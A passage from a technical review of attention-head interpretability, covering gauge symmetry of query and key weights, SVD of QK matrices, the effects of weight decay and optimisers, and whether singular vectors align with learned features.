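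Binding is the problem of remembering which things belong together. Each prompt puts nine objects in nine labelled boxes, and the model must name the box that contains a given object. A head can find the box by the object's place in the list or by the object's identity. In the heads examined, the subspace for place usually had rank 2 or 3 and the subspace for identity rank 9 or 10. Exchanging either subspace moved some of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it. The test for place used objects that had not been the queried object when ΔC was computed, so the place subspace is not specific to one object.

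### How a gauge change affects the recovered subspaces

ΔC consists of queries and keys, so it depends on the gauge. M turns it into M^(-T) ΔC M^T. Since M^T is the inverse of M^(-T), this is what mathematicians call a similarity transformation. It preserves the trace, the eigenvalues and the exact rank, but generally not the singular values, on which the 99% rule relies. For example, ΔC = diag(1, 0.5) has an estimated rank of 2. With M = [[1, 4], [0, 1]], it becomes

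[[1, 0], [−2, 0.5]]

The larger singular value now accounts for 99.1% of the total, so the estimated rank is 1, although the head has not changed.

When the SVD keeps every non-zero singular value, the query subspace transforms by M^(-T), as the queries do, and the key subspace transforms by M, as the keys do. But Lee and colleagues project vectors onto these subspaces orthogonally, and M need not preserve right angles. In the running example, the query is (1, 2), the key is (3, 1), and their dot product is 5. If a property's query subspace is the first axis, the query's projection onto it is (1, 0), which contributes 3 to the score. After the shear M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the query is (1, 1), the key is (4, 1), and the subspace is the line through the origin and (1, −1). The query is now orthogonal to that line, so the same property contributes 0.

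This affects both the exchange experiments and Lee and colleagues' further analysis, which divides each score into parts due to place, identity and neither. The problem is probably smaller in practice than in the example. Rotations of the head's space don't cause it, and with rotary position encoding the only other freedom is one scale per pair of coordinates. Kim's measurements also suggest that trained models are often close to balanced. One could remove the dependence by first converting a plain head to balanced factors or, with rotary encoding, by giving each coordinate pair equal norms in W_Q and W_K.

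The size of the cosine similarity between a query and a key also depends on the gauge, because M preserves their dot product but changes their lengths, by which the cosine is divided. Luger and colleagues examined a head that attends from the name of a country to cities outside it. In 185 sentences listing four of the country's cities and one foreign city, the head attended most from the country to the foreign city 98% of the time. After subtracting averages, they found that a country's query had a mean cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a mean cosine of +0.17. The negative sign for a given country and city is a fact about the head, since changing the lengths cannot change the sign of the cosine.

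For another head, they compared the keys of different features to see which ones the head treats as similar to "correct answer". M does not preserve dot products between keys, so in a plain head even the sign of such a dot product depends on the gauge.

### Position and content

Two properties of a token need neither a dictionary nor contrasting pairs, because averaging can separate them. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2024), Song and Zhong write the residual vector at position t as

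μ + pos_t + cvec

μ is the average over all texts and positions, pos_t is the average at position t minus μ, and cvec is everything else. If we ignore μ, the score is a sum of four gauge-invariant parts: position with position, position with content, content with position, and content with content.

Song and Zhong used this split to examine GPT-2 heads with attention patterns associated with induction. The position–position part is responsible for attention to neighbouring tokens, while the content–content part is responsible for attention to earlier copies of the current token or to the tokens that followed them. This suggests that induction matches tokens and does not rely on memorised distances.

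Leaving μ aside has some effect, because on the query side it acts like a query bias. Song and Zhong also acknowledge that they did not thoroughly study the part of cvec specific to single tokens, though it is not negligible. The split captures less in models that do not add position to the residual stream. The relative size of the positional part is about 0.8 in GPT-2 but between 0.07 and 0.21 in Llama 2, which uses rotary encoding.

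Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, combined a similar split with the SVD. They studied two image models, ViT-B/16, which was trained on labelled images, and DINOv2, which was trained without labels. Both models divide a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. Using 5,000 images, they divided each patch's vector into an overall average, a positional part and a content part. For each SVD term of B, they measured how much of σ_i (u_i · x)(v_i · y) comes from each combination of parts.

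Combinations involving content account for most of the total in both models, especially in later layers. Combinations of content with position have a larger share in DINOv2, where one term, for example, links the left of an image to a face. Individual SVD terms tend to specialise in one kind of combination, which partly explains, at a coarse level, what they respond to. However, the measure is computed on scores, so it also counts contributions that the softmax cancels.

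Doshi and colleagues checked the split by training linear classifiers to predict a patch's position from its content part, and the classifiers did no better than chance. This result is almost guaranteed, because subtracting the average at each position leaves a linear classifier nothing to use. Content could still reveal position in other ways, such as by varying more at the centre of an image than at its edges.

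### Errors inherited from the features

Because the score is bilinear, the terms add up to it whatever features one chooses, so an exact sum is not evidence for the features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) summarises the criticisms of sparse autoencoders: different dictionaries can fit the same data, repeated training can give different features, and training uses only the model's activations, not its weights. The last criticism matters here because a direction can be prominent in the residual stream without affecting a particular head's scores.

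Larger dictionaries do not necessarily help. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features on attention activations in Qwen3-1.7B. With the same number of features active at once, the larger dictionary was less stable in recovering the model's performance. The paper suggests it splits features into finer, less consistent ones. If a dictionary split each member of a pair into ten variants, one rule would become a hundred entries. A single example could still have a clear top pair, but the rule behind the examples would be harder to see.

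Kamath and colleagues can answer part of this objection. Their error terms measure how much of a score the dictionary fails to explain, and they test features by intervening on the original model. For example, when they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of a chosen set of heads, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence that those heads use the direction, but weaker evidence for the dictionary, since a different dictionary might contain a similar direction under another description and pass the same test.

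Lee and colleagues avoid the errors of a dictionary, but they have to know which property to look for. If a second property always accompanies the chosen one in the prompts, ΔC contains both. A comparison with random subspaces shows that the recovered subspace matters, but does not rule out such a mixture. They acknowledge that a property defined by people need not be the unit in which a model represents features, and they report the part of each score that their subspaces leave unexplained. They suggest unsupervised decomposition as a natural next step, but say its components may be hard to interpret when several make a head attend to the same token.

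## Removing or breaking the redundant freedom in the model itself

The methods so far aim to describe trained weights in a way that does not depend on the gauge. One could instead remove or break the freedom earlier, in the model's design or training. Ordinary training with weight decay already removes the freedom to stretch queries while shrinking keys, but not the freedom to rotate both.

### What training does to the two matrices

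Gradient flow is an idealised form of training in which the weights move continuously in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Let G be the d × d matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of B. Without RoPE, the loss depends on W_Q and W_K only through B = W_Q^T W_K, so the chain rule gives

dW_Q/dt = −W_K G^T and dW_K/dt = −W_Q G

By the product rule,

d(W_Q W_Q^T)/dt = −W_K G^T W_Q^T − W_Q G W_K^T

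The rate of change of W_K W_K^T consists of the same two terms in the opposite order. The difference

C = W_Q W_Q^T − W_K W_K^T

therefore stays constant, whatever the data. C is zero for balanced factors, so gradient flow never balances a head that starts out unbalanced. In the running example with B = diag(3, 1), the original weights have C = diag(−8, 0) and the sheared weights have C = [[−9, −2], [−2, 1]]. The two heads are equivalent at the start, but gradient flow can never bring them to the same weights.

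Weight decay of strength λ adds −λW_Q and −λW_K to the two rates. This adds −2λC to the rate of change of C, which now shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt). Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove this exponential approach to balance and work out what it does to B. Balanced factors have the smallest combined squared norm of any pair with product B, and this minimum is twice the sum of B's singular values. In the example, the original weights give 12, the sheared weights 14 and the balanced weights 8, which is 2 × (3 + 1). Near balance, the penalty is therefore

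(λ/2)(|W_Q|² + |W_K|²) = λ(σ_1 + σ_2 + … + σ_r)

The sum on the right is the nuclear norm of B. Penalising it favours low rank, because reducing a singular value by a given amount lowers the penalty by the same amount however small the value already is. Kobayashi and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that learns a target matrix as a product of two factors. The model sets the target's singular values below λ to zero and reduces the others by λ. With λ = 0.5, singular values of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. If the model learns a single matrix instead, the same penalty divides all five values by 1.5, so none becomes zero.

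Weight decay balances the query and key matrices but leaves rotations of the head's d_h-dimensional space free. For d_h = 64 and no RoPE, this reduces the number of free dimensions from 4,096 to 2,016. The rotation a head ends up with depends on its initial weights.

With RoPE, the loss depends on more than B, and C as a whole is no longer constant under gradient flow. Gradient flow still conserves one number per coordinate pair, the squared norm of the pair's two query rows minus that of its two key rows. Weight decay drives this number to zero. The penalty on a pair then becomes λ times the norm of its query rows times the norm of its key rows, which favours dropping whole coordinate pairs, but not necessarily singular directions of B.

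### Where Adam departs from gradient flow

Real training takes finite steps, but these alone have little effect on C. A gradient descent step of size η changes C by only η²(g_Q g_Q^T − g_K g_K^T), where g_Q and g_K are the gradients. Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, has a larger effect. It divides the gradient of each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so the terms in the derivation no longer cancel.

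Adam also treats rotated versions of the same head differently. With its averaging switched off, it uses only the signs of the gradients. A gradient of (1, 0) then gives a step of length 1 along the first axis. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (0.71, 0.71), which gives a 41% longer step of (1, 1). Training with Adam could therefore favour some rotations over others, even though the head computes the same thing in all of them.

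AdamW, the usual version, applies weight decay separately by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. Kobayashi and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, its resting points are those of a penalised loss with a different λ. They have no guarantee that the imbalance shrinks exponentially under AdamW, so they measured it in a two-layer transformer trained to recall pairs of tokens. It vanished quickly, and faster with stronger decay. How much imbalance remains also depends on the length of training. In a GPT-style model that Karbevski and Mijoski trained for 60,000 steps with a standard decay of 0.1, the decay alone would shrink an initial imbalance to about 2% of its size.

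The evidence from large models is less direct. Kobayashi and colleagues found that corresponding rows of W_Q and W_K mostly have similar norms in the first head of each layer of Llama 2 7B. But if both matrices start with random entries of the same variance, these norms are already within a few per cent of each other before training, and gradient flow would preserve the match without weight decay. The recall experiment is better evidence that decay is responsible, because it varied the decay.

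### How far weight decay lowers the rank

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained language models with 125 million parameters. They measured rank by counting how many singular values make up 95% of the total. Stronger weight decay on the attention weights lowered the rank, and the common setting of 0.1 already reduced it noticeably. The effect on prediction was small. With the MLP decay fixed at 0.1, perplexity was 11.72 with no attention decay, 11.67 with 0.1 and 11.70 with 0.25, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03.

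The default weight decay had less effect in a later experiment at a larger scale. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2. A decay of 0.1 left the QK matrices close to full rank, as they were in the fully trained public model. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the QK matrices but hardly changed that of the OV matrices. The derivation applies equally to both products, so it doesn't explain this difference.

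Models trained with more decay than the default also learned new tasks better during later fine-tuning. Han and colleagues conjecture that the lower rank helps by keeping the model from fitting noise. But stronger decay also made representations easier to separate linearly and reduced overfitting, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rank. Standard training does not reliably reduce the number of singular vectors needed to explain a head.

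### Breaking the rotations with random biases

The leftover rotations are harmless under gradient flow, because the gradient has no component in a direction that leaves the loss unchanged. However, many optimisers have momentum, so they continue partly in the direction of earlier steps. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) argue in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* that rotations can then hinder training. They rely on Noether's theorem from physics, by which a continuous symmetry of the dynamics implies a conserved quantity, which for rotations is angular momentum.

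They were mainly interested in Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), an optimiser that needs less memory than Adam but had performed poorly on transformers. It moves the weights like a frictionless particle that becomes heavier as the loss falls, so it slows down near good solutions. Its total energy is fixed, so any energy that goes into rotating W_Q and W_K together can't be used to lower the loss, and conservation of angular momentum prevents the rotation from dying out.

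Their remedy is to add a random vector b_Q to the queries and another, b_V, to the values. The training code draws new vectors for each batch instead of learning them. The entries of b_Q have mean 0.5, which gives the head's space a preferred direction. A fixed vector would still allow rotations that leave it unchanged, so the vectors must vary between batches to break those too. There is no key bias because the softmax would cancel it. After training, the model uses the mean biases.

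Silverstein and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models with 124 million parameters on 500 million tokens, using ECD, stochastic gradient descent with momentum (SGDM), AdamW and SOAP, an adaptive method that approximately respects rotations. The first two columns of results give the lower of the validation losses from two runs. The last column comes from a separate comparison in which the model learned its biases.

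| Optimiser | No biases | Random biases | Learned biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| SGDM | 3.84 | 3.67 | 3.30 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 | 3.00 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 | 3.38 |

Random biases helped the three optimisers that respect rotations at least approximately, and made AdamW worse. This fits the theory, although the theory doesn't explain why AdamW did worse. The results with learned biases are harder to reconcile with it. A learned bias can rotate along with the queries, which restores the symmetry, yet ECD did as well with learned biases as with random ones. Silverstein and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may come mostly from having biases at all.

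The paper's measurements also raise doubts about the proposed cause. In ECD models without biases, rotation accounted for at most 0.4% of the speed of the query and key weights, and for 11–14% of the speed of the value and output weights. With biases, the shares were about 5% and 12–15%, so the models did not rotate less. The size of the gain also depends on the activation function in the MLPs. The runs in the table used one with learned slopes. With GELU, the more common choice for GPT-2, ECD reached an average loss of 3.17 without biases, and breaking the symmetry improved this by only 0.03.

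### Whether the preferred direction makes heads interpretable

Silverstein and colleagues also claim that random biases make heads easier to interpret. Like any query bias, the mean of b_Q adds the same term, b_Q · W_K y, to the score of a token y whichever token attends to it. Training can therefore raise attention to a class of tokens by turning their keys towards b_Q, or lower it by turning them away.

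To test this, they computed the keys of all vocabulary items in each head and selected the 15 items whose keys aligned most closely with b_Q. In ECD models with random biases, the average cosine for these tokens was 0.73, compared with 0.49 in models without biases. One first-layer head favoured words such as "Considering", "Given" and "Overall", and disfavoured word fragments such as "oll" and "arn". All 12 ECD models examined favoured words that begin sentences, and 11 of them disfavoured junk tokens such as encoding errors. Several of the 12 share a random seed, so they are not fully independent.

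This is reasonable evidence that training uses the preferred direction, particularly in the first layer. Later layers receive much more than token embeddings, so a key computed from the embedding alone may differ from the one the head uses. The evidence that the direction helps the model reason is weak. On a set of 14 small logic tasks, random biases raised ECD's accuracy by an average of 4.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 8.8. Silverstein and colleagues do not consider this gain significant. Across 11 GELU models, the gain correlated at 0.72 with how strongly the heads favoured punctuation. However, the researchers compared several token categories with the results and did not test the link by altering the direction in a trained model.

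The method also makes only a small part of a head readable. Once training is over and the bias is fixed at its mean, any M for which M^(-T) leaves that vector unchanged still gives an equivalent head. For d_h = 64, this requirement removes 64 of the 4,096 free dimensions. The readable part is the residual-stream vector W_K^T b_Q, which is gauge-invariant, but its contribution to the attention score does not depend on the attending token. GPT-2's learned query biases also define such a vector, and one can read it in the same way without changing how the model is trained.

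### Working only with invariant quantities

A preferred direction is itself an arbitrary choice. In *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, the physicists François and Ravera object that such a choice may obscure the relations between tokens that a model has learned. They propose instead to write the whole computation in quantities that the symmetries leave unchanged.

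The invariant quantities for the weights are the QK and OV matrices. The proposed quantities for the residual vectors are the dot products x_i · x_j between all pairs of tokens, which stay the same if the whole residual stream rotates. A more flexible version uses x_i^T A x_j with a learned matrix A, but this is invariant only if A rotates along with the vectors. The third part of the programme changes the optimiser so that it takes no steps along directions that leave the function unchanged. This would make no difference to plain gradient descent, because the gradient has no component along those directions, but it could matter for Adam or for optimisers with momentum.

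Storing B in place of its factors takes six times as many numbers in GPT-2 small, and training must keep B's rank at 64 or below for the head to remain the same kind of head. The table of dot products grows with the square of the text's length. A score equal to x_i · x_j would also be the same in both directions, so it could not include the antisymmetric part T that trained heads have. The learned matrix A avoids this problem, but it plays the same role as B.

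Nobody yet knows how well such a model would perform. François and Ravera present a mathematical framework with sketches of algorithms, and leave benchmarks to future work. They do not claim better accuracy or more efficient training. They also note that LayerNorm, biases and the nonlinear functions in MLPs reduce the symmetry of a real transformer, so some of the reductions could only be partial or approximate.

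### Setting the query matrix to the identity

Karbevski and Mijoski go further and remove the query weights altogether. They do this with a change of coordinates for the entire residual stream, which is a larger symmetry than the gauge transformation M. M alone has too few free entries to remove the query weights. In GPT-2 small, it has 4,096 per head, while the head's query matrix has 49,152 entries.

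In GPT-2 small, stacking the query matrices of all 12 heads in a layer, with 64 rows each, gives a square matrix A with 768 rows, which is almost always invertible. We can replace every residual vector x by A x if we also multiply each matrix that reads from the stream by A^(-1) on the right and each matrix that writes to it by A on the left. The model still computes the same function, but the layer's stacked query matrix becomes A A^(-1), the identity. The first head's query is then the first 64 coordinates of the new residual vector, the second head's query is the next 64, and so on.

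This works for one layer of a transformer without normalisation. The next layer needs a different A, but the skip connections carry the residual vector past each layer in the old coordinates. Karbevski and Mijoski prove that one can remove the query weights from every layer if there is no skip connection around the MLPs, because each MLP's output matrix can then convert the vector to the next layer's coordinates. Removing them from every layer also works if all layers share the same weights, since they then need the same A.

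They also asked whether an MLP could absorb its own skip connection, using the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, flipping the sign of a neuron's input weights changes the MLP's output by a linear term. To absorb the skip connection, the terms from some set of neurons would have to add up to exactly the vector it carries. With randomly chosen weights, the probability of this is zero, but an approximate solution may be good enough. In an experiment with random matrices, trained GELU networks reproduced, with an error of 4–6%, the function that a change of coordinates requires.

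LayerNorm is a further obstacle because it divides each vector by the standard deviation of its coordinates, which A changes by different factors for different vectors. The neighbouring MLP would have to compensate with a nonlinear function that it cannot represent exactly. Setting W_Q to the identity in an ordinary GPT-style model therefore restricts the model rather than just fixing a gauge, and only training can show whether the restriction does harm.

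Karbevski and Mijoski trained five models from scratch on the same roughly 29.5 billion tokens of web text, in the same order. The parameter counts exclude embeddings.

| Model | Parameters | Peak learning rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.95M | 0.0006 | 2.944 |
| Standard, smaller MLPs | 77.88M | 0.0006 | 2.955 |
| Standard, smaller d | 79.73M | 0.0006 | 2.956 |
| W_Q = identity | 77.88M | 0.0016 | 2.944 |
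| W_Q = identity, larger MLPs | 84.95M | 0.0022 | 2.929 |

The model without query weights matched the standard one with 8% fewer parameters, and did better when the saved parameters went into the MLPs. This result is less conclusive because Karbevski and Mijoski searched for a good learning rate for the reduced models but kept the conventional one for the standard models. They argue that the reduced models tolerate larger steps because their scores depend on one learned matrix rather than a product of two. That may be right, but without a similar search for the standard models, we cannot tell how much of the 0.015 gain comes from the design. They also halved the scale of the reduced models' attention scores, because the scores would otherwise start about 1.8 times too large. They leave repeated runs and larger models to future work.

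The results show that a small language model can do without a separate query matrix. Removing it fixes M in every layer and leaves each head's QK matrix zero outside 64 known rows. This only ties the head's coordinates to those of the residual stream, so it does not make those rows meaningful. The squared norm of W_K now equals that of B, so weight decay shrinks all of B's singular values by the same factor and no longer favours low rank.

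### Aligning two models before merging them

None of these changes helps with models that already exist, and for those the symmetry has a practical use. Engineers sometimes merge two trained models by averaging their weights, which fails completely for the sign-flipped heads described earlier. A smaller rotation does less damage but still changes the head. Suppose that both models contain the head with B = diag(3, 1), and both have balanced weights, but the second model's queries and keys are rotated by a quarter turn R. The averaged matrices are (I + R)/2 times the first model's matrices. Since R + R^T = 0 for a quarter turn, the merged head has the QK matrix

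W_Q^T (I + R)^T (I + R) W_K / 4 = B/2

The two original heads agree on every score, and the merged head halves them all.

One can avoid this by rotating the second model's head before averaging. If its matrices are W_Q' and W_K', the task is to find the rotation or reflection R that minimises

|W_Q − R W_Q'|² + |W_K − R W_K'|²

Finding the orthogonal matrix R that best aligns a head of the second model with its counterpart in the first is a standard problem with an exact solution. If U S V^T is the SVD of W_Q W_Q'^T + W_K W_K'^T, then R = U V^T. If weight decay has balanced both heads, rotations and reflections are the only gauge differences left to remove. With RoPE, R can only rotate each coordinate pair separately. In either case, one must first match the heads of the two models. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses rotations of attention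 heads in a similar way for model fusion.

Averaging the QK matrices themselves would make alignment within the head unnecessary. But the average of two rank-64 matrices can have rank 128, and a head with 64 dimensions can only represent a matrix of rank 64 or less, so one would have to discard up to half of the average's singular directions.

Tran and colleagues align models to test for linear mode connectivity, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line between two models' weights. In the example above, the loss could rise at the midpoint even though the two models are the same function. Such a barrier between unaligned models is therefore poor evidence that they have learned different solutions. It would be better evidence if it remained after the best possible alignment, because no choice of gauge could then explain it.

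## Whether singular vectors correspond to features

Fixing the gauge does not show which directions in the residual stream a head responds to. The SVD gives candidates from the weights, and sparse autoencoders give candidates from the activations. If the two agreed, a researcher could find a head's features from B without training a sparse autoencoder. Franco and colleagues argue that singular vectors should often align with features. They support this with a toy model, three theorems and an indirect test on GPT-2 and on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training.

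### A toy model with known features

Nobody has a list of a real model's features to compare with its singular vectors, so Franco and colleagues built a small network whose features they could observe. Each token is a sum of learned feature vectors with random strengths, and the network must recover the strengths from the sum. Without an attention head, this is the network that arranged 20 features in 10 dimensions as opposite pairs. Franco and colleagues then added a head and gave it a target score for each pair of tokens:

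Σ_i Σ_j T_ij a_i b_j

As before, a_i and b_j are the features' strengths in the attending and attended tokens. The researchers choose the numbers T_ij. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any difference between the head's attention weights and the weights that the target scores would produce.

In the simplest run, only one T_ij was non-zero, so the head had to detect one feature f in the attending token and one feature g in the attended token. After training, B had a single large singular value, with its left singular vector along f and its right singular vector along g. Both features had also become orthogonal to all the others.

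The alignment arises because B g must have a large dot product with f and small ones with the other features, which pulls B g towards f. Likewise, B^T f moves towards g. B^T B g is therefore roughly a multiple of g, which makes g a right singular vector.

A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest, with values of T_ij from 26 down to 7. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the targets. In a run with four pairs, both the weights and the features adjusted. The most important pair aligned first. Its left singular vector reached its final position by about step 1,500, while the feature hardly moved. The next singular vector kept moving until about step 4,000, and then its feature shifted abruptly, apparently to become orthogonal to the first.

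The result held for different numbers of features, head dimensions, context lengths and random seeds. It failed when each feature appeared in less than about 4% of tokens, because the head's input then rarely contained a complete pair. But two design choices favour alignment. The target is a list of feature pairs, which assumes that a head's task has this form. And in every run with several pairs, each pair had a different target value, which keeps the singular values distinct.

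### What the theorems require

For the first theorem, Franco and colleagues hold the features fixed and train only B. Let Σ_X be the sum of x_i x_i^T over all features x_i that can occur in the attending token, and Σ_Y the same sum for the attended token. If only the pair f and g matters, the trained matrix is a positive multiple of

(Σ_X^(-1) f)(Σ_Y^(-1) g)^T

The singular vectors are therefore Σ_X^(-1) f and Σ_Y^(-1) g, which need not point along f and g. They are detectors, which respond to one feature while ignoring the others as far as possible. Suppose the attending token can contain f = (1, 0) and a second feature h = (0.8, 0.6). Then

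Σ_X = [[1.64, 0.48], [0.48, 0.36]] and Σ_X^(-1) f = (1, −1.33)

The detector is orthogonal to h, but its cosine with f is only 0.6, so taking the singular vector as the feature would give a direction 53 degrees off. Multiplying the detector by Σ_X, which Franco and colleagues call anti-whitening, recovers (1, 0).

The theorem is narrower than its informal statement, which gives a target score of 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. A bilinear score generally cannot follow that rule when there are more features than dimensions. Franco and colleagues therefore define the target by the matrix above, the least-squares approximation to the rule, and prove that this matrix is the only minimum of the training loss.

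If the features are isotropic, meaning that they spread equally in all directions, Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity and the alignment is exact. The second theorem covers small departures from isotropy. With N features in d dimensions, write Σ_X = (N/d)(I + E_X), and let ε be the largest absolute eigenvalue of E_X. If the attended side has the same ε, the sine of the angle between singular vector and feature is below

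τ/(1 − τ), where τ = 4ε² + 4ε

This bound guarantees something only when it is less than 1, which requires ε to be below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues measured values of ε between 10 and 55, depending on the layer, using a public dictionary of 24,576 sparse autoencoder features as a stand-in for GPT-2's features. At these values, the theorem guarantees nothing about GPT-2.

To see what happens at such values, they froze a set of isotropic features, stretched it along one random direction and trained only the head. Even near the strongest distortion seen in GPT-2, the mean cosine between features and their best-matching singular vectors stayed above 0.75, and anti-whitening raised it considerably. The 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds, because the singular vectors in this experiment form a complete basis of a 10-dimensional space, and a random direction has a cosine of about 0.61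 with the closest vector of such a basis.

The third theorem holds B fixed, assumes that one pair of features already lies along the leading singular vectors, and lets a second pair move. If the training loss penalises overlap between features, and an orthogonal arrangement fits the attention target equally well, then the best solution is orthogonal.

### Heads with more features than dimensions

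Superposition is an obstacle to singular vectors aligning with features, because a head has at most d_h pairs of singular vectors, with the left vectors orthogonal to one another and the right vectors likewise. Franco and colleagues reply that only the features a given head uses have to align, and that training makes those features orthogonal.

In a real model, this solution would use up many of the available dimensions. If all 40 features of interest in the large toy run are orthogonal to everything else, the remaining 60 must share 10 dimensions. A layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, each with 64 terms in its SVD. If every term needed its own two features, orthogonal to all others, the layer would need 1,536 orthogonal directions in a space of 768 dimensions. Heads can share features, and many terms may not matter, but the toy model has only one head, so no other heads need directions in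 the same space.

Franco and colleagues also tried giving the head more pairs than it could hold. With a head dimension of 5 and between 5 and 10 pairs, the most important pairs kept their own singular vectors, while the least important ones shared the term with the smallest singular value. Doubling all the sizes gave the same pattern. The head could no longer distinguish between the pairs that shared a term, and could match the query feature of one with the key feature of another. Most singular vectors still corresponded to single features.

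This is encouraging for heads that need only a few more features than they have dimensions, and whose features differ clearly in importance. It does not cover heads that must compare thousands of words on equal terms, such as head 3.0 of GPT-2 small, which attends to earlier copies of the current token. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) found that this head uses a broad set of SVD terms, as expected if any difference between two words can matter. Its 64 singular directions are too few for each word it recognises to have its own.

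### Sparse attention decomposition

Nobody can observe a real model's features directly, so Franco and colleagues test a consequence of alignment. If each singular vector matches one feature, and two tokens contain only a few of the features a head responds to, then only a few terms σ_i (u_i · x)(v_i · y) should be large. They call this sparse attention decomposition.

Because the softmax compares scores, they apply the test to relative attention, which is the score of the attended token minus the average score of the other tokens. Replacing y in each term by y minus the average of the other tokens splits this difference in the same way. They measure sparsity over the n terms t_i by

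(average of |t_i|)² / (average of t_i²)

This equals 1 if all the terms have the same size and 1/n if only one is non-zero. In the toy model, it fell most during training when the tokens contained one pair of interest, less with two pairs, and least with none.

Pythia-160M behaved similarly. Franco and colleagues followed 12 heads that earlier work had linked to the IOI task, and the terms became sparser on average as training progressed, though some heads changed little. The largest terms often had small singular values, so a few dominant singular values cannot explain the sparsity. The sparsity also disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values.

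These results all come from one sentence about Simon, Andrew and a basketball. The random rotation is also a limited control, because rotating the singular vectors while leaving the singular values in place produces a different QK matrix, with different scores. It does not test whether the SVD gives sparser terms than other ways of splitting the same B. A closer comparison would start from balanced query and key matrices, rotate both by the same random rotation, and measure the sparsity of the 64 coordinate products, which always add up to the original score.

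The evidence from GPT-2 small covers more text but uses a cruder measure. Franco and Crovella count the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the score. For heads that put over half their attention on one token, the count across 256 IOI prompts was typically 20 or fewer out of 64, and often 2 or 3. They found a similar pattern on 256 unrelated passages, so the pattern is not specific to IOI. Head 8.6, which helps suppress the repeated name, consistently used about six terms, and head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly used one. Franco and colleagues later repeated the count for relative attention and again found small numbers, including 1 to 4 for the Pythia heads.

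Such counts can be small by chance, because positive and negative terms cancel. Suppose a head's 64 terms are random numbers from a normal distribution, and their sum is one standard deviation above its mean of zero. The four or five largest terms typically add up to that much. A head that attends strongly usually has a larger total, so chance may not explain the observed counts. The random-rotation test does not settle this, because it covers only the other measure of sparsity.

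### Sparse terms without aligned features

Even genuine sparsity is not enough to show that singular vectors align with features. Suppose a head has three singular vectors on each side, along the coordinate axes, and the model's features point along (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Matching any feature with itself uses only two of the three terms, yet each feature has a cosine of only 0.71 with its nearest singular vectors. Each singular vector overlaps with two features, so naming it after either one would be wrong.

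With 64 singular vectors, there are 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, so a head could respond to many more features than it has dimensions and still use only two or three terms for each. Features that share a vector would interfere with each other. In 2024, Franco and Crovella wrote that if features are only nearly orthogonal, singular vectors are more likely to encode them sparsely than to match them one to one. The later paper uses sparsity as a test of alignment, but an overlapping code would also pass that test.

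Singular vectors could also align with directions that many features share. Language models' residual vectors tend to cluster around a few common directions, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors may align with them. A term could then be large in many texts without representing a particular property. Subtracting the average key, as relative attention does, removes only the part of a common direction that stays constant across tokens.

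Interventions give better evidence that the selected directions matter. Franco and Crovella removed the part of an earlier head's output that lay along the singular vectors selected for a later head. Almost every removal tested made GPT-2 worse at the IOI task, and doubling the same part generally improved performance. Most of these edits barely changed the residual vector's direction, with a cosine above 0.999 between the old and new vectors. For comparison, they repeated the edits with singular vectors chosen at random from the rest. But this is a weak control, because the selection rule leaves out a group of vectors whose net contribution to the score is zero or negative.

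### Singular values that nearly coincide

Near-ties between singular values make the individual vectors sensitive to small changes in B. Consider

diag(3.01, 2.99) and [[3.01, 0.01], [0.01, 2.99]]

The second matrix differs from the first by about 0.3% of the singular values, but its singular vectors are rotated by 22.5 degrees. If the singular values were 3 and 1, the same change would rotate the vectors by only 0.3 degrees. For small changes, the angle in radians is roughly the size of the change divided by the gap between the singular values.

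If a head's 64 singular values decrease by a constant ratio and the largest is ten times the smallest, each is about 4% larger than the next. A perturbation of a few per cent, which might come from a different stretch of training, can then mix neighbouring singular vectors substantially. The toy model's widely spaced targets avoid this problem, so its close alignment does not show that singular vectors would separate two equally important feature pairs.

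Even when singular vectors mix, the space they span remains stable as long as a clear gap separates their singular values from the rest. Researchers can therefore interpret that space instead of the individual vectors, and Franco and colleagues allow for features that occupy several singular vectors. This works when a few singular values cluster together, but if the values are evenly spaced, there is no obvious place to divide the list. Adding small random changes to B and repeating the SVD would at least show which individual vectors are too unstable to interpret.

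### The inner product of the residual stream

The requirement that singular vectors be orthogonal and have length one depends on how one measures lengths and angles in the residual stream. Let B = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], with singular values 3 and 1. The leading singular vector on both sides points along (1, 1). Now halve the second coordinate of every residual vector, so that (x_1, x_2) becomes (x_1, x_2/2). To keep every score the same, B must become

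B' = [[2, 2], [2, 8]]

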